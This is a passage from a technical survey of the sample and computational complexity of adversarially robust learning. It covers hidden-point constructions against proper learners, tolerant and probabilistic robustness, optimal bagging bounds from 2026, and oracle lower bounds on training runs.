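Suppose two inputs, A and B, both have the label 1. The adversary can move an input anywhere within a fixed distance, and A and B are far enough apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. The class contains four hypotheses. Each outputs 0 at a few hidden points of its own and 1 everywhere else.

| Hypothesis | Hidden points | Robust error at A | Robust error at B |
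|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | none | no | no |
| h₂ | one near A | yes | no |
| h₃ | one near B | no | yes |
| h₄ | one near A and one near B | yes | yes |

All four hypotheses output 1 at A and B, so they perform identically on ordinary test data. But they differ in where they make robust errors: one at neither input, one only at A, one only at B, and one at both. With three inputs, the same construction gives eight hypotheses and four hidden points near each input. With N inputs, it gives 2^N hypotheses.

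The class still has VC dimension 1. To shatter two points, it would need one hypothesis that outputs 0 at both and another that outputs 0 at only one. But no two hypotheses share a hidden point, so at most one outputs 0 at any given point.

The robust loss of a hypothesis h on a labelled example (x, y) is 1 if h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x), and 0 otherwise. The robust-loss class is the set of these loss functions, one for each hypothesis. With N inputs, this class shatters all N examples, so its VC dimension is at least N. That dimension can therefore be arbitrarily large while d stays at 1.

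### Guessing which inputs occur

To make learning hard, Montasser and colleagues keep only hypotheses that fail at a fixed number of inputs. With three inputs A, B and C, they keep the three hypotheses that each have exactly one hidden point. The data come from only two of the inputs, each with probability 1/2. The hypothesis whose hidden point is near the third input therefore has zero robust risk.

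The learner knows the class and the perturbation map, so it can work out where each hypothesis fails. It does not know which inputs occur, and the labels do not help because they are all 1. Suppose it sees one example, at A. It should avoid the hypothesis that fails near A, but B and C are equally likely to be the other input. Half the time it picks the hypothesis that fails near the other input and has a robust risk of ½, so its expected robust risk is ¼.

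The general version has 3m inputs, and each hypothesis fails at exactly m of them. The data are uniform over 2m inputs, which we choose at random. After m examples the learner has seen at most m inputs. It can pick a hypothesis that fails only at unseen inputs, but each unseen input belongs to the data with probability at least ½. On average, then, at least m/2 of the failures are at inputs that occur, and the expected robust risk is at least

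(m/2) / (2m) = ¼.

Since a risk cannot exceed 1, this average implies that for some choice of the 2m inputs, the robust risk is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues state the result in this form. For large m, even the best proper learner does much worse, with a robust risk near 27% almost every time.

The constant function 1 has zero robust risk, but it is not in the class. An improper learner can still output it, for example by taking the majority vote of any three hypotheses.

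### One class for every sample size

For any fixed m, a larger sample solves the problem. A sample of 10m examples misses fewer than 1% of the 2m inputs on average, and RERM makes no robust errors on inputs in the sample, so its expected risk is below 1%. Montasser and colleagues therefore create a separate block of 3m inputs for each m = 1, 2, 3, … and put all the hypotheses into one class, so that no sample size is enough.

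Without an adjustment, a hypothesis built for block 5 would output 1 everywhere in block 8, so a learner with data from block 8 could choose it and have zero risk. Montasser and colleagues therefore make each hypothesis output 0 at every input in the other blocks. When the data come from block m, a hypothesis from another block is then wrong on every example. The learner has to choose among the hypotheses for block m, and m examples are too few to choose well.

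The VC dimension is still 1:

- Two inputs in the same block get the same label from every hypothesis.
- Two inputs in different blocks never both get the label 1.
- Only one hypothesis outputs 0 at a given hidden point, so the class cannot shatter any pair that includes a hidden point.

The theorem concerns sample sizes fixed before the distribution is chosen, as does the result on rarely distinguished targets under error-region risk. Each hard distribution has finitely many inputs, so a large enough sample contains them all.

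### Uniform convergence

The usual justification for minimizing training error is uniform convergence, which means that with a large enough sample, all hypotheses in the class simultaneously have training error close to their true error. The required sample size depends on the VC dimension of the class of losses. For ordinary error, this equals d, the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, but for robust error it can be large even when d is small.

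In block m, a sample of m examples misses at least m of the 2m inputs that occur. Some hypothesis fails only on inputs the sample missed, so its robust error is 0 on the sample and ½ on the distribution. The perfect hypothesis also has robust error 0 on the sample, so RERM may return either one. The sample would give a fair estimate of the robust error of any hypothesis fixed in advance, but RERM chooses among many hypotheses after seeing the data. A fresh test set would reveal the bad choice.

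RERM works when the robust-loss class has a finite VC dimension. If each input has at most k perturbations, that dimension is at most of order d log k. Montasser notes that a single run of RERM then needs about d log k / ε examples, up to smaller factors. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if each can move up to 8 steps in either direction, k is at most 17^3072 and log₂ k is at most about 12,600. Proper learning is therefore possible for such images whenever d is finite, but this guarantee may require thousands of times as many examples as ordinary learning.

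The hard construction also needs many perturbations of each input. To make a learner with 10 examples fail, it uses 30 inputs with about 10 million hidden points near each. For 100 examples, it uses 300 inputs with more than 10^81 hidden points near each. Images have enough possible perturbations for this, but neural networks' errors may not be arranged this way. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper and improper learning differ for any particular class of networks.

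### Linear classifiers with contrived perturbation sets

Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) proved in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* that proper learning can also fail for linear classifiers, which look less artificial than classifiers that err at isolated points. Their class contains every linear classifier whose boundary passes within a distance W of the origin.

In the plane, draw a circle around the origin with a radius slightly larger than W. Every classifier's boundary cuts this circle, so every classifier outputs 1 somewhere on it. Divide the circle into arcs short enough that, for each arc, some classifier outputs 1 only within that arc. Take 3m inputs labeled 0 and assign a different group of m inputs to each arc. The adversary may move an input to any arc whose group includes that input.

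Every classifier now has a robust error on at least m inputs, and for each group of m inputs, some classifier has robust errors only on that group, so the earlier counting argument applies. The limit W is essential because without it the learner could move the boundary far away and output 0 on the whole circle.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that such perturbation sets are unlikely in practice. When the perturbation sets are balls of equal radius, RERM learns linear classifiers from about as many examples as ordinary learning requires.

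### Competing with a slightly more robust hypothesis

A defender rarely knows the attacker's exact budget, so the learner's goal need not depend on it exactly. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) makes the goal easier by using two budgets. The adversary has budget ρ, but the learner only has to compete with the best hypothesis in the class against a larger budget, (1 + γ)ρ. The number γ > 0 is the tolerance, and the requirement is

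risk of h at budget ρ ≤ lowest risk in the class at budget (1 + γ)ρ, plus ε.

Proper learning can still be impossible. If the inputs in the hidden-point construction are far enough apart, even the larger perturbation sets do not overlap. The adversary can reach each hidden point at either budget, so every hypothesis has the same robust loss at both budgets.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) prove a stronger version in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*. They give each hypothesis its own prime number p and put its errors at distances ρ/p, ρ/p², ρ/p³ and so on from each input where it should fail. No power of one prime equals a power of another, so the hypotheses still share no hidden points. But their errors now come arbitrarily close to the inputs, so a proper learner fails even against an adversary with a millionth of the budget. They only sketch how to combine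 the classes for different sample sizes, and that step needs the same adjustment as in 2019.

Tolerance does allow a simple learner that is nearly proper. It runs RERM with the larger budget and then smooths the result, labelling each point z with the majority label that the RERM hypothesis gives within distance γρ of z. This removes isolated errors. The smoothed classifier can be wrong at a perturbation of x only if the RERM hypothesis is wrong on at least half of a ball of radius γρ, all of it within (1 + γ)ρ of x. Errors that fill a fixed share of the larger perturbation set cannot escape a large enough sample. When some hypothesis has zero risk at the larger budget, the learner needs about

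(d × (log d + n log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples in n dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. The smoothed classifier usually lies outside the class, but its boundary stays close to that of a hypothesis in it. Ashtiani and colleagues call the learner "almost proper".

Bhattacharjee and colleagues keep the learner fully proper and restrict the class instead. They call a class regular if, roughly, for each hypothesis in it, every point lies in a small ball on which that hypothesis gives a single label. This rules out isolated errors. For regular classes, RERM with slightly enlarged perturbation sets succeeds as a tolerant learner, even if the original sets are as contrived as those in the circle example. Linear classifiers are regular, so tolerance removes the impossibility for them.

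### Ignoring a small share of the perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) weaken the loss in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They fix a distribution over each perturbation set, such as the uniform one, and count an error at x only if h mislabels more than a share q of the perturbations. With q = 1%, h has to be right on at least 99% of them, so errors at isolated points no longer matter.

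Even so, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) proved in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that for every q with 0 ≤ q < 1, some class of VC dimension 1 has no successful proper learner. In their construction, all hypotheses mislabel the same region near each input, and this region fills exactly a share q of the perturbation set, which is the most allowed. Each hypothesis also mislabels a small extra region of its own near the inputs where it should fail. With q = 10% and 30 inputs, a hypothesis mislabels either exactly 10% of a perturbation set, which is allowed, or up to a billionth more, which counts as an error.

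Proper learning becomes possible again if the loss has no such jump. For example, the loss at x could be

min(share of perturbations that h mislabels / q, 1),

which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Raman and colleagues proved that minimizing the average of such a loss on the sample works for every class of finite VC dimension.

They also keep the jump but make the comparison easier by letting the learner mislabel a share q of the perturbations, while the hypotheses it is compared with may mislabel only a smaller share q*. A proper learner then needs about d/((q − q*)²ε²) examples, up to logarithmic factors. With q = 10% and q* = 5%, that is 400 times the d/ε² of ordinary agnostic learning.

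Plain RERM is enough if the hypotheses it is compared with must be right on every perturbation. Given about d/(q²ε²) examples, its output mislabels more than a share q of the perturbations on a fraction of inputs at most ε above the best robust risk in the class. In the hidden-point construction, random noise has zero probability of hitting the errors of RERM's output, but an attacker who searches for them can succeed on up to half of the inputs.

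### Gaps that exist only for proper learners

Robey and colleagues argued that adversarially robust learning can require arbitrarily many examples, while probabilistically robust learning requires no more than ordinary learning. Under corrupted-input risk, the claim about adversarial robustness is true only of proper learners when d is finite, because the theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri bounds the number of examples an improper learner needs. Raman and colleagues proved that the claim about probabilistic robustness fails for some classes if the learner must be proper.

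By the same theorem, the impossibility for linear classifiers disappears for improper learners, even when the perturbation sets are contrived.

Montasser and colleagues showed that when each input has at most k perturbations, there are classes for which a proper learner needs a number of examples that grows with log k. The improper learner in Montasser's 2026 paper avoids this factor. It also needs no extra examples when the tolerance γ is small or the dimension n is high, so the smoothed learner's bound depends on γ and n because of the method, not because of the difficulty of the problem.

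Improper learning does not help with the hard pairs under error-region risk or with the two Gaussian classes, because those lower bounds hold even for learners that can output any classifier.

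## Majority votes and the sample size that suffices for every perturbation map

A learner that may output any classifier can reach low corrupted-input risk for every class of finite VC dimension d and every perturbation map. Montasser and colleagues proved this in 2019, in the same paper that showed how proper learners can fail. Their learner outputs a majority vote among hypotheses from the class. Their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in d, and it took seven years to find out that learning does not require that many. In this section, robust risk again means corrupted-input risk.

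### Where the factor d* came from

The 2019 bound on the sample size in the realizable setting is, up to logarithmic factors,

(d × d* + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The dual VC dimension d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. For d = 10 that is 2,047, so the bound scales with d·d* = 20,470, while the ordinary bound scales with d = 10. Many natural classes have a smaller d*. For linear classifiers, d* is about d, so d·d* is about d².

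The proof uses sample compression. Suppose a learner's output depends on only s of its m training examples but is correct on all m. The other m − s examples then serve as test data, and the output's risk is at most about s/m, up to logarithmic factors. The same bound holds for robust risk if the output is robustly correct on all m examples.

To find such an output, Montasser and colleagues use boosting, which combines many mediocre hypotheses into an accurate vote. They first add every perturbation of every training example to the sample. For any weighting of these points, running RERM on only some set of about d training examples gives a hypothesis that is right on more than two thirds of the weight. Boosting then shifts weight towards the points that the hypotheses so far get wrong. After enough rounds, at every perturbed point, at least 5/9 of the hypotheses are right.

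This vote may contain many hypotheses, but a random selection of about d* of them still has a correct majority at every point. About d* are enough because the hypotheses now act as the sample, and each input acts as a function to estimate from that sample. Each hypothesis depends on about d examples, so the smaller vote depends on about d × d* examples.

### The bounds of 2026

Montasser, in August 2026, and Hanneke and Shaeiri, independently in September, removed the factor d*. In the realizable setting, a number of examples of order

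(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

is enough for every perturbation map. No learner can improve on this order for all maps, because one of the maps is U(x) = {x}, which gives ordinary PAC learning and its classical lower bound.

The two papers differ in the agnostic setting. Hanneke and Shaeiri need (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, again up to a constant, which is optimal. Montasser proved that his learner's risk exceeds the best in the class by at most about

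√((d log² m + log(1/δ)) / m).

The extra log² m is not negligible. At m = 60,000 the square of the natural logarithm is 121.

Hanneke and Shaeiri also proved a finer bound that depends on R*, the lowest robust risk in the class. Their learner exceeds R* by at most a constant times

√(R* × (d + log(1/δ)) / m) + (d + log(1/δ)) / m.

When R* is zero, only the second term remains, which gives the realizable rate. When R* is 1% and the learner should come within one percentage point of it, the required sample size is of order 100 × (d + log(1/δ)), compared with 10,000 × (d + log(1/δ)) under the general agnostic formula.

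Both learners are forms of bagging, a heuristic that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains the same method on many random subsamples and takes a majority vote. Larsen had already proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that bagging achieves the optimal rate in ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas emerged from repeated exchanges with two AI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

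### At most 60d errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, binomial bagging, runs RERM on every subset of the sample and labels each point by a majority vote of the 2^m resulting hypotheses. It is impractical to run in this form, but it makes the proof short.

Suppose some hypothesis in the class is robustly correct on a sample of m examples. For each example (xᵢ, yᵢ), binomial bagging on the other m − 1 examples produces a vote. Let q be the number of examples for which this vote mislabels at least one perturbation of xᵢ. The lemma states that q is at most 60d for every perturbation map and every m.

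For each of the q examples, let zᵢ be a perturbation of xᵢ that the vote gets wrong. The rest of the proof uses only one fact about the perturbation map: if a subset contains example i, then RERM on that subset returns a hypothesis that is correct on every perturbation of xᵢ, including zᵢ.

Half of all subsets leave out example i, and these subsets vote when we test on example i. The vote is wrong at zᵢ, so at least half of the voting subsets, or a quarter of all 2^m subsets, give a hypothesis that is wrong there. Averaged over all subsets, a hypothesis is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q witnesses.

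**Find subsets with many errors.** Let p be the share of subsets whose hypothesis is wrong at q/5 or more of the witnesses. Each of these makes at most q errors and each of the others fewer than q/5, so the average is at most

p × q + (1 − p) × q/5.

This can reach q/4 only if p is at least 1/16.

**Apply Sauer's lemma.** A class of VC dimension d can label q points in at most (eq/d)^d ways when q ≥ d, where e ≈ 2.718. So the hypotheses produce at most that many patterns of right and wrong answers on the witnesses. With d = 10 and q = 600, the limit is about 10^22 patterns, out of more than 10^180 conceivable ones. At least one sixteenth of all subsets have to share these few patterns, so a single pattern with q/5 or more errors must come from at least a share

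1 / (16 × (eq/d)^d)

of all subsets.

**Compare with the subsets that could produce it.** A subset that produces this pattern cannot contain any example whose witness the pattern gets wrong. It must leave out at least q/5 particular examples, and only a share 2^(−q/5) of all subsets, or less, does so. Therefore

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 × (eq/d)^d.

At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 × 163^d. The left side is larger even for d = 1, where the values are 4,096 and roughly 2,600. It remains larger for every q above 60d because it grows exponentially in q, while the right side grows only polynomially. So q cannot exceed 60d.

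### From left-out examples to a guarantee

The examples are independent draws from one distribution, so any of the m is equally likely to be the fresh one. The expected robust risk of binomial bagging after m − 1 examples is therefore the expected value of q/m, which is at most 60d/m. With d = 10 and m = 60,000, this is 600/60,000, or 1%. The constant 60 has to cover d = 1. For d = 10, the last inequality already fails at q = 349, so the expected risk is below 0.6%. With d* = 2,047, the 2019 bound would have required a sample of order two million for a risk of 1%, ignoring its constants and logarithms.

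A PAC guarantee requires the risk to be small with high probability, not only on average. An expected risk of 1% is compatible with a one-in-ten chance of a risk of 10%. To rule this out without many more examples, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply binomial bagging to the first t examples for every t from m/4 to m − 1, and then take a majority vote among the resulting classifiers. Example t + 1 is a fresh test of the classifier built from the first t. There are enough of these tests that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average robust risk of the classifiers is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m. If the majority vote is wrong at some perturbation, at least half of the classifiers are wrong there too, so the robust risk of the vote is at most twice this average.

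### Why a vote can succeed when every voter fails

Among any three hypotheses from the class with hidden points, at most one is wrong on any perturbed input, because no two of them share a hidden point. The adversary can fool each hypothesis with some perturbation, but it has to use the same perturbation on all three, so the other two outvote the one it fools.

Suppose ten voters are each wrong at a different perturbation of x. Every voter then makes a robust error at x. But at most one voter is wrong at any given perturbation, so the majority vote is correct at all of them.

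Montasser's proof bounds this share directly. Choose in advance one perturbation φ(x) for every input x. Whether a hypothesis is right at φ(x) is an ordinary learning problem of VC dimension at most d, and RERM makes no errors on its training examples in that problem. The ordinary theory then gives

average over (x, y) of [probability that RERM is wrong at φ(x)]² ≤ c × d/m,

where c is a constant and the probability is over a fresh sample of m examples. The bound holds for every choice of φ, including the one that picks the perturbation at which RERM is most likely to be wrong.

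This last choice is allowed because that perturbation depends on the distribution of samples, not on any particular sample, so we can fix it before drawing the data. For a single trained hypothesis, the worst perturbation depends on the sample that produced the hypothesis, so no φ fixed in advance can match it for every sample. The argument therefore establishes robustness for the majority vote but not for the individual hypotheses in it.

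A real learner has only one sample, so Montasser replaces the fresh samples with bootstrap samples, drawn at random from the training set with replacement. A bootstrap sample misses any given example with probability at least 1/e (about 37%), compared with ½ in binomial bagging. A leave-one-out argument then extends the bound to the majority vote.

The squared bound comes from work on ordinary learning. In *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) split the sample into three parts, train one classifier on each, and take the majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the classifiers are wrong. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of inputs where this happens is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m, so three classifiers are enough to achieve the optimal rate for ordinary learning. With an adversary, three are not always enough, because for some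 classes the learner must run RERM about d* times however much data it has.

For some classes, a proper learner can imitate the vote. The projection number of a class is the smallest k ≥ 2 with the following property: for any finite collection of hypotheses, the class contains one that agrees with their majority wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent. If k is finite, Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain a proper robust learner from a sample of order

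(k × d × log k + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The class with hidden points has no finite k. In a large collection of hypotheses from one block of inputs, at most one outputs 0 at any given point of the block or its perturbation sets, so the majority vote is 1 throughout that region. But every hypothesis in the class outputs 0 somewhere in the region, so none matches the majority vote throughout it.

### When no hypothesis is perfect

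The counting argument fails in the agnostic setting, because RERM may be wrong even on its own training subset. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare RERM's errors on the random half of the sample it trains on with its errors on the omitted half. On the training half, RERM makes no more robust errors than the best hypothesis for the full sample does. With the witnesses fixed, a hypothesis from a class of VC dimension d makes, on average, at most about √(dm) more errors on the omitted half than on the training half, even if we choose the hypothesis after seeing the split.

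This would already give an excess risk of order √(d/m), but not the finer bound with R*. To get that bound, the analysis allows a small extra loss α on each example. An excess of √(dm) over m examples averages √(d/m) per example, which shrinks as m grows, so the total excess beyond this allowance is at most about d/α, which does not grow with m.

To use this bound, the learner must record the share of hypotheses that output 1 at each point, without rounding it at ½. It computes these shares from roughly the first two thirds of the sample and uses the last third to find the cut-off with the fewest robust errors. The number α appears only in the proof, so the learner doesn't need α, R* or d as inputs.

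Montasser reduces the agnostic problem to the realizable one, as the 2019 paper did. His learner runs RERM once on the full sample to find the largest part of it on which some hypothesis is robustly correct, then boosts the realizable learner on that part. The method is simple and works with any realizable learner, but it adds the factor log² m.

The finer bound also reduces the number of unlabelled inputs that the semi-supervised learner of Attias, Hanneke and Mansour needs. That learner labels a few of these inputs wrongly, so the robust risk R* of the best hypothesis in the class may be about ε on them. When R* is that small, about (d + log(1/δ))/ε inputs are still enough, without the factor d*.

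### Perturbation sets of limited size

Before 2019, one way to get a finite bound was to limit the adversary to k perturbations of each input. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, treated learning as a game in which the adversary picks among these k options and the learner picks a random mixture of hypotheses. They proved that a sample of order

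(k log k × d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

is enough. An earlier bound from 2015 grew with 1/ε⁴ and covered only finite classes.

Montasser and colleagues used compression to reduce k log k to roughly log k, a factor that the 2026 bound removes. With m examples and k perturbations of each, there are only mk perturbed points, so boosting needs about log(mk) rounds, and each round uses about d examples.

Even an adversary limited to changing ten bits of a 1,000-bit string can produce about 2.7 × 10^23 versions of it. For this adversary, the factor that multiplies d was about 2 × 10^25 in the 2018 bound and about 78 with compression, and is now a constant.

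### How this agrees with the other lower bounds

Earlier sections described problems in which an adversary does raise the number of examples, sometimes exponentially. None of them contradicts the 2026 theorem.

The Gaussian clouds are unusually easy to learn without an adversary, and even with one they require far fewer examples than the ordinary worst case. In 100 million dimensions, the best robust learner needed about 112 examples for a robust error of 1%, while the theorem's bound for linear classifiers is of order d/ε, or ten billion. The theorem also limits how many extra examples an adversary can make necessary, because the robust sample size is at most of the order of the ordinary worst case for every distribution and perturbation map.

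The exponential bounds use error-region risk. In the example of a 20-bit conjunction and ten flips, a learner that always outputs 0 has an error-region risk of about 59%. Its corrupted-input risk is about one in a million, because no perturbation changes a constant output. The learner therefore needs no data to keep its corrupted-input risk low.

The theorem concerns a vote among exact RERM solutions. Adversarial training, as engineers use it, produces one approximate solution, which may fail in the way a single voter can, so the theorem does not imply that adversarial training needs no extra data. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would shrink the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Their theorem makes this worth trying but does not predict the result, because its constants are too large for the bound to be very informative for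 a data set the size of CIFAR-10.

### The sample size for one particular perturbation map

The bound with d covers the worst perturbation map, and a given map may require far fewer examples. For example, the class of all functions on an infinite set has infinite VC dimension, and no ordinary learner can learn it. But if the adversary can turn any input into any other, only a constant function can have zero robust risk, and the learner can identify the constant from a single example. Similarly, linear classifiers with infinitely many features become learnable if the adversary can rewrite all but 20 of the features, because the learner can ignore all features except those 20.

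Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, found a measure that gives the sample size needed for each pair of class and perturbation map, up to logarithmic factors. The measure generalizes the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced for ordinary learning in 1994.

The ordinary graph on n fixed inputs has a vertex for each way the class can label them and an edge between any two labelings that differ at exactly one input. For three points on a line and a class of thresholds, the labelings are 000, 001, 011 and 111, and the graph is a path. If the learner has seen that the first point has label 0 and the third has label 1, the middle point could have either label. The edge between 001 and 011 represents this uncertainty. If we give every edge a direction, the learner can predict the middle point's label from the labeling that this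 edge points to.

The learner then makes one leave-one-out error for each edge that leaves the true labeling. If every edge of the path points towards 111, each labeling has at most one outgoing edge. In general, the edges can be directed so that each labeling has at most d outgoing edges, which gives an expected error of at most d/n after n − 1 examples.

This method fails against an adversary because the learner receives a perturbation z without the input x it came from. If the learner built a graph from the training inputs and z, two perturbations of the same x could lead to different graphs and different predictions.

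The vertices of the global one-inclusion graph are therefore all the sets of n labelled examples on which some hypothesis in the class is robustly correct. Two of these data sets are neighbours if they share n − 1 examples and their remaining examples have opposite labels and a common perturbation z. The direction of the edge determines what the learner predicts at z after training on the n − 1 shared examples. The number of robust leave-one-out errors on a data set equals the number of its examples that have at least one outgoing edge.

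Any learner's predictions can be used to direct the edges, so the best choice of directions gives a close-to-optimal learner. After 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected risk is at most four times the lowest that any learner can guarantee after n examples.

The new measure, D, is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph resists every choice of directions, in the sense that some data set always has n/3 or more examples with outgoing edges. Montasser and colleagues proved that a class is robustly learnable under a given map exactly when D is finite, and that the sample size lies between the orders

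D/ε and (D × log²(D/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

This learner uses the whole perturbation map, including the perturbation sets of inputs it has never seen. The 2022 paper shows that a learner without this information can do worse. Its example has many pairs of inputs, one labelled 1 and one labelled 0, with a point z between them that the adversary can reach from only one of the two, chosen by an independent coin flip for each pair. The class can label the points z in every possible way. A learner given the map can label every z correctly without any data. A "local" learner, which sees only the perturbation sets of its training examples, has to guess at every pair it has not seen. With 3m pairs and m examples, at least two thirds of the pairs are unseen, and guessing causes an error at a quarter of their inputs on average, so the expected risk is at least 1/6.

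RERM and binomial bagging are both local in this sense. The class in this example has infinite VC dimension, so the 2026 theorem does not cover it. When d is finite, the theorem implies that local knowledge is enough to achieve the best rate that holds for all maps.

In 2022 the known upper bound on D was about d × d*, and Montasser and colleagues conjectured that D is at most a constant times d. Montasser's leave-one-out bound proves the conjecture, and Hanneke and Shaeiri's lemma gives an explicit constant. If each edge points to the label that binomial bagging predicts, no data set has more than 60d examples with outgoing edges. So n/3 can be at most 60d, and D is at most 180d.

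D is awkward to compute because its definition refers to every possible choice of directions. The 2019 paper proposed a simpler measure, the largest number of points z such that the adversary can reach each z from two inputs, one for each label, and for every choice of labels some hypothesis is robustly correct on all the corresponding inputs. The sample size must be at least on the order of this number divided by ε. But the researchers who proposed the measure later conjectured that it can stay bounded while D grows without limit, in which case it could not characterize learnability.

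Their preferred candidate is the full-degree dimension, the largest n for which some finite part of the global graph consists entirely of data sets in which each of the n examples has an edge. It does not involve directions, and it equals the VC dimension when there is no adversary. The conjecture is that, for fixed ε and δ, the sample size is proportional to this dimension for every class and every perturbation map. Hanneke and Shaeiri listed the conjecture as open in September 2026.

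## How many training runs or attacks a robust learner needs

Order d/ε examples are enough for low corrupted-input risk, but a learner also has to find its hypotheses. Binomial bagging would run RERM on all 2^m subsets of the sample, and for a large neural network even one run of adversarial training takes a lot of computation. A learner with plenty of data can therefore still fail because it lacks the computation for enough training runs, or for enough attacks on its own classifiers.

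Theorists count training runs using an oracle model. The learner does not know the hypothesis class and can access it only by submitting labelled data sets to an oracle, which runs RERM on each one and returns the resulting hypothesis. The learner may evaluate the returned hypotheses on any input, choose each data set based on earlier results, and combine the hypotheses in any way. Computing time between calls is not counted.

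The 2019 learner makes on the order of m^d calls in this model, which is about 2 × 10^14 for d = 3 and 60,000 examples. Montasser's bagging learner makes on the order of d* + log(1/δ) calls, whatever the sample size. Its runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, whereas each round of boosting depends on the previous one.

### Why 14 runs can fail when 15 would do

Montasser also proved that some classes require this many calls. For every d and every sample size m, he constructed classes with VC dimension d and the largest possible dual dimension, d* = 2^(d+1) − 1. For any learner that makes fewer than d* calls, there is such a class and a realizable distribution on which its robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. For d = 3, d* is 15, so 14 calls are not enough at any sample size.

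In the construction for d = 3, each point that the adversary can produce has a default label and a list of at most seven hypotheses that are exceptions. The hypotheses on the list give the point the opposite label, and all others give it the default label. Every combination of default label and list has a point. The points come in many blocks, which are copies of the same collection, but Montasser shuffles each block separately, so the learner cannot tell a point's default label or exceptions from its name.

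To generate an example, we pick a random block, a random label y and a random set A of hypotheses. The adversary can use any point in the block whose default label is y and whose exceptions all belong to A. Each hypothesis in A is an exception at one of these points, so it makes a robust error, while hypotheses outside A make none. The set A never includes the target and omits each of the other hypotheses with probability 1/15,000. The target therefore has zero robust risk, and each of the others has a robust risk above 99.99%.

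A learner that knew the class would need no data, because the correct label is always the default. A learner with any 15 different hypotheses would also need no data, because at most seven of them give a different label at any point, so the majority vote is always the default label. With 14 hypotheses the vote can be tied, and the proof shows that no other way of combining them works either.

The learner is unlikely to receive the target. A hypothesis remains a candidate if A left it out in every training example. This is very rare for any one hypothesis, but the class has 15,000^(m+1) hypotheses, so about 15,000 candidates remain on average. The learner can't tell from the sample which candidate is the target, so 14 calls return it with a probability below 1/1,000.

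We split the 14 returned hypotheses into two groups of seven. Each block has a point p, with default label 1 and the first group as exceptions, and a point q, with default label 0 and the second group as exceptions.

| Hypotheses | Label at p | Label at q |
|---|---|---|
| First group of seven | 0 | 0 |
| Second group of seven | 1 | 1 |
| Target and all others | 1 | 0 |

Every returned hypothesis gives p and q the same label, although the correct labels differ, so each hypothesis mislabels p or q. With 15 returned hypotheses, at least eight would mislabel the same one, which is more than a list can hold.

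In a block that the training sample missed, the learner may be able to find p and q but cannot tell which is which, because swapping them would not change the output of any hypothesis it returns. The perturbation map does not help, because every set of points in a block is the perturbation set of some input. If the learner gives both points the same label, the adversary can use p or q to cause an error on half of the examples. If it gives them different labels, it is equally likely to get both right or both wrong. The average risk is ½ in either case, even for an improper learner.

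The oracle might still reveal which point is which, since its choice among equally good hypotheses could depend on how Montasser shuffled the blocks. But for 1,000 examples, its 14 answers together contain at most about 194,000 bits, and the construction has about 67 billion blocks, so the learner finds out almost nothing about a typical block. After allowing for this and the other small probabilities, the expected risk is still above 0.49.

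Three training runs are always enough in ordinary learning, but with an adversary the worst case for d = 10 requires at least 2,047. However, the classes that require so many runs are artificial. With 1,000 examples, the class for d = 3 has about 10^4,180 members. For linear classifiers, d* is about d, so bagging needs runs roughly in proportion to the number of features, though the lower bound does not rule out fewer.

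### Building a robust learner from an ordinary one

RERM takes the perturbations into account, but most existing training algorithms do not. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) studies how many calls to a non-robust algorithm a robust learner needs when it knows the perturbation map and each input has at most k perturbations.

Like the 2019 learner, the method adds every perturbation of every training example to the data, but it runs two nested boosting loops. The inner loop takes a small subset of the examples with all their perturbations and boosts the ordinary algorithm until a majority vote is right on all of them. This vote does the job of RERM. The outer loop then boosts these votes in the same way as the 2019 learner boosted the outputs of RERM. Each loop takes about log(mk) rounds, so the total number of calls is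 of order

(log m + log k)² + log(1/δ).

The number of examples does not depend on k. For the adversary who can change ten bits of a 1,000-bit string, k is about 2.7 × 10^23, and the formula gives roughly 9,600 calls with a million examples, ignoring constants. The 2018 method of Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour needs more than k calls. Montasser points out that bagging improves reductions of this kind. Using it in place of the outer loop would replace one of the two logarithms with a factor that depends on d*.

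Some growth with log k is unavoidable. For every large enough k, Montasser and colleagues constructed a perturbation map for which any such method needs at least

log k / log(2/ε)

calls for some class and some ordinary learner, unless it has more than k⁹/8 examples. With k = 2.7 × 10^23 and ε = 1%, this is 11 calls. To see where the formula might come from, suppose each new hypothesis is wrong on a share ε/2 of the perturbations that all the earlier ones got wrong. After T calls, a share (ε/2)^T of the perturbations still has no hypothesis that labels them correctly, and this share contains at least one perturbation until T exceeds the bound.

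The theorem uses an ordinary learner whose possible outputs have VC dimension 1, so requiring a simple learner does not remove the dependence on k. A lower bound like this would be easy to prove with a very complicated learner, whose possible outputs have a VC dimension proportional to k. The upper bound grows with the square of log k, which leaves a gap between the two bounds.

In practice, storage may be a bigger obstacle than the number of calls, since nobody can store 10^23 perturbations of each example. Montasser and colleagues note that the learner does not need the full list if it can sample perturbations with the probabilities that boosting assigns to them.

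### Attacks in place of a known perturbation map

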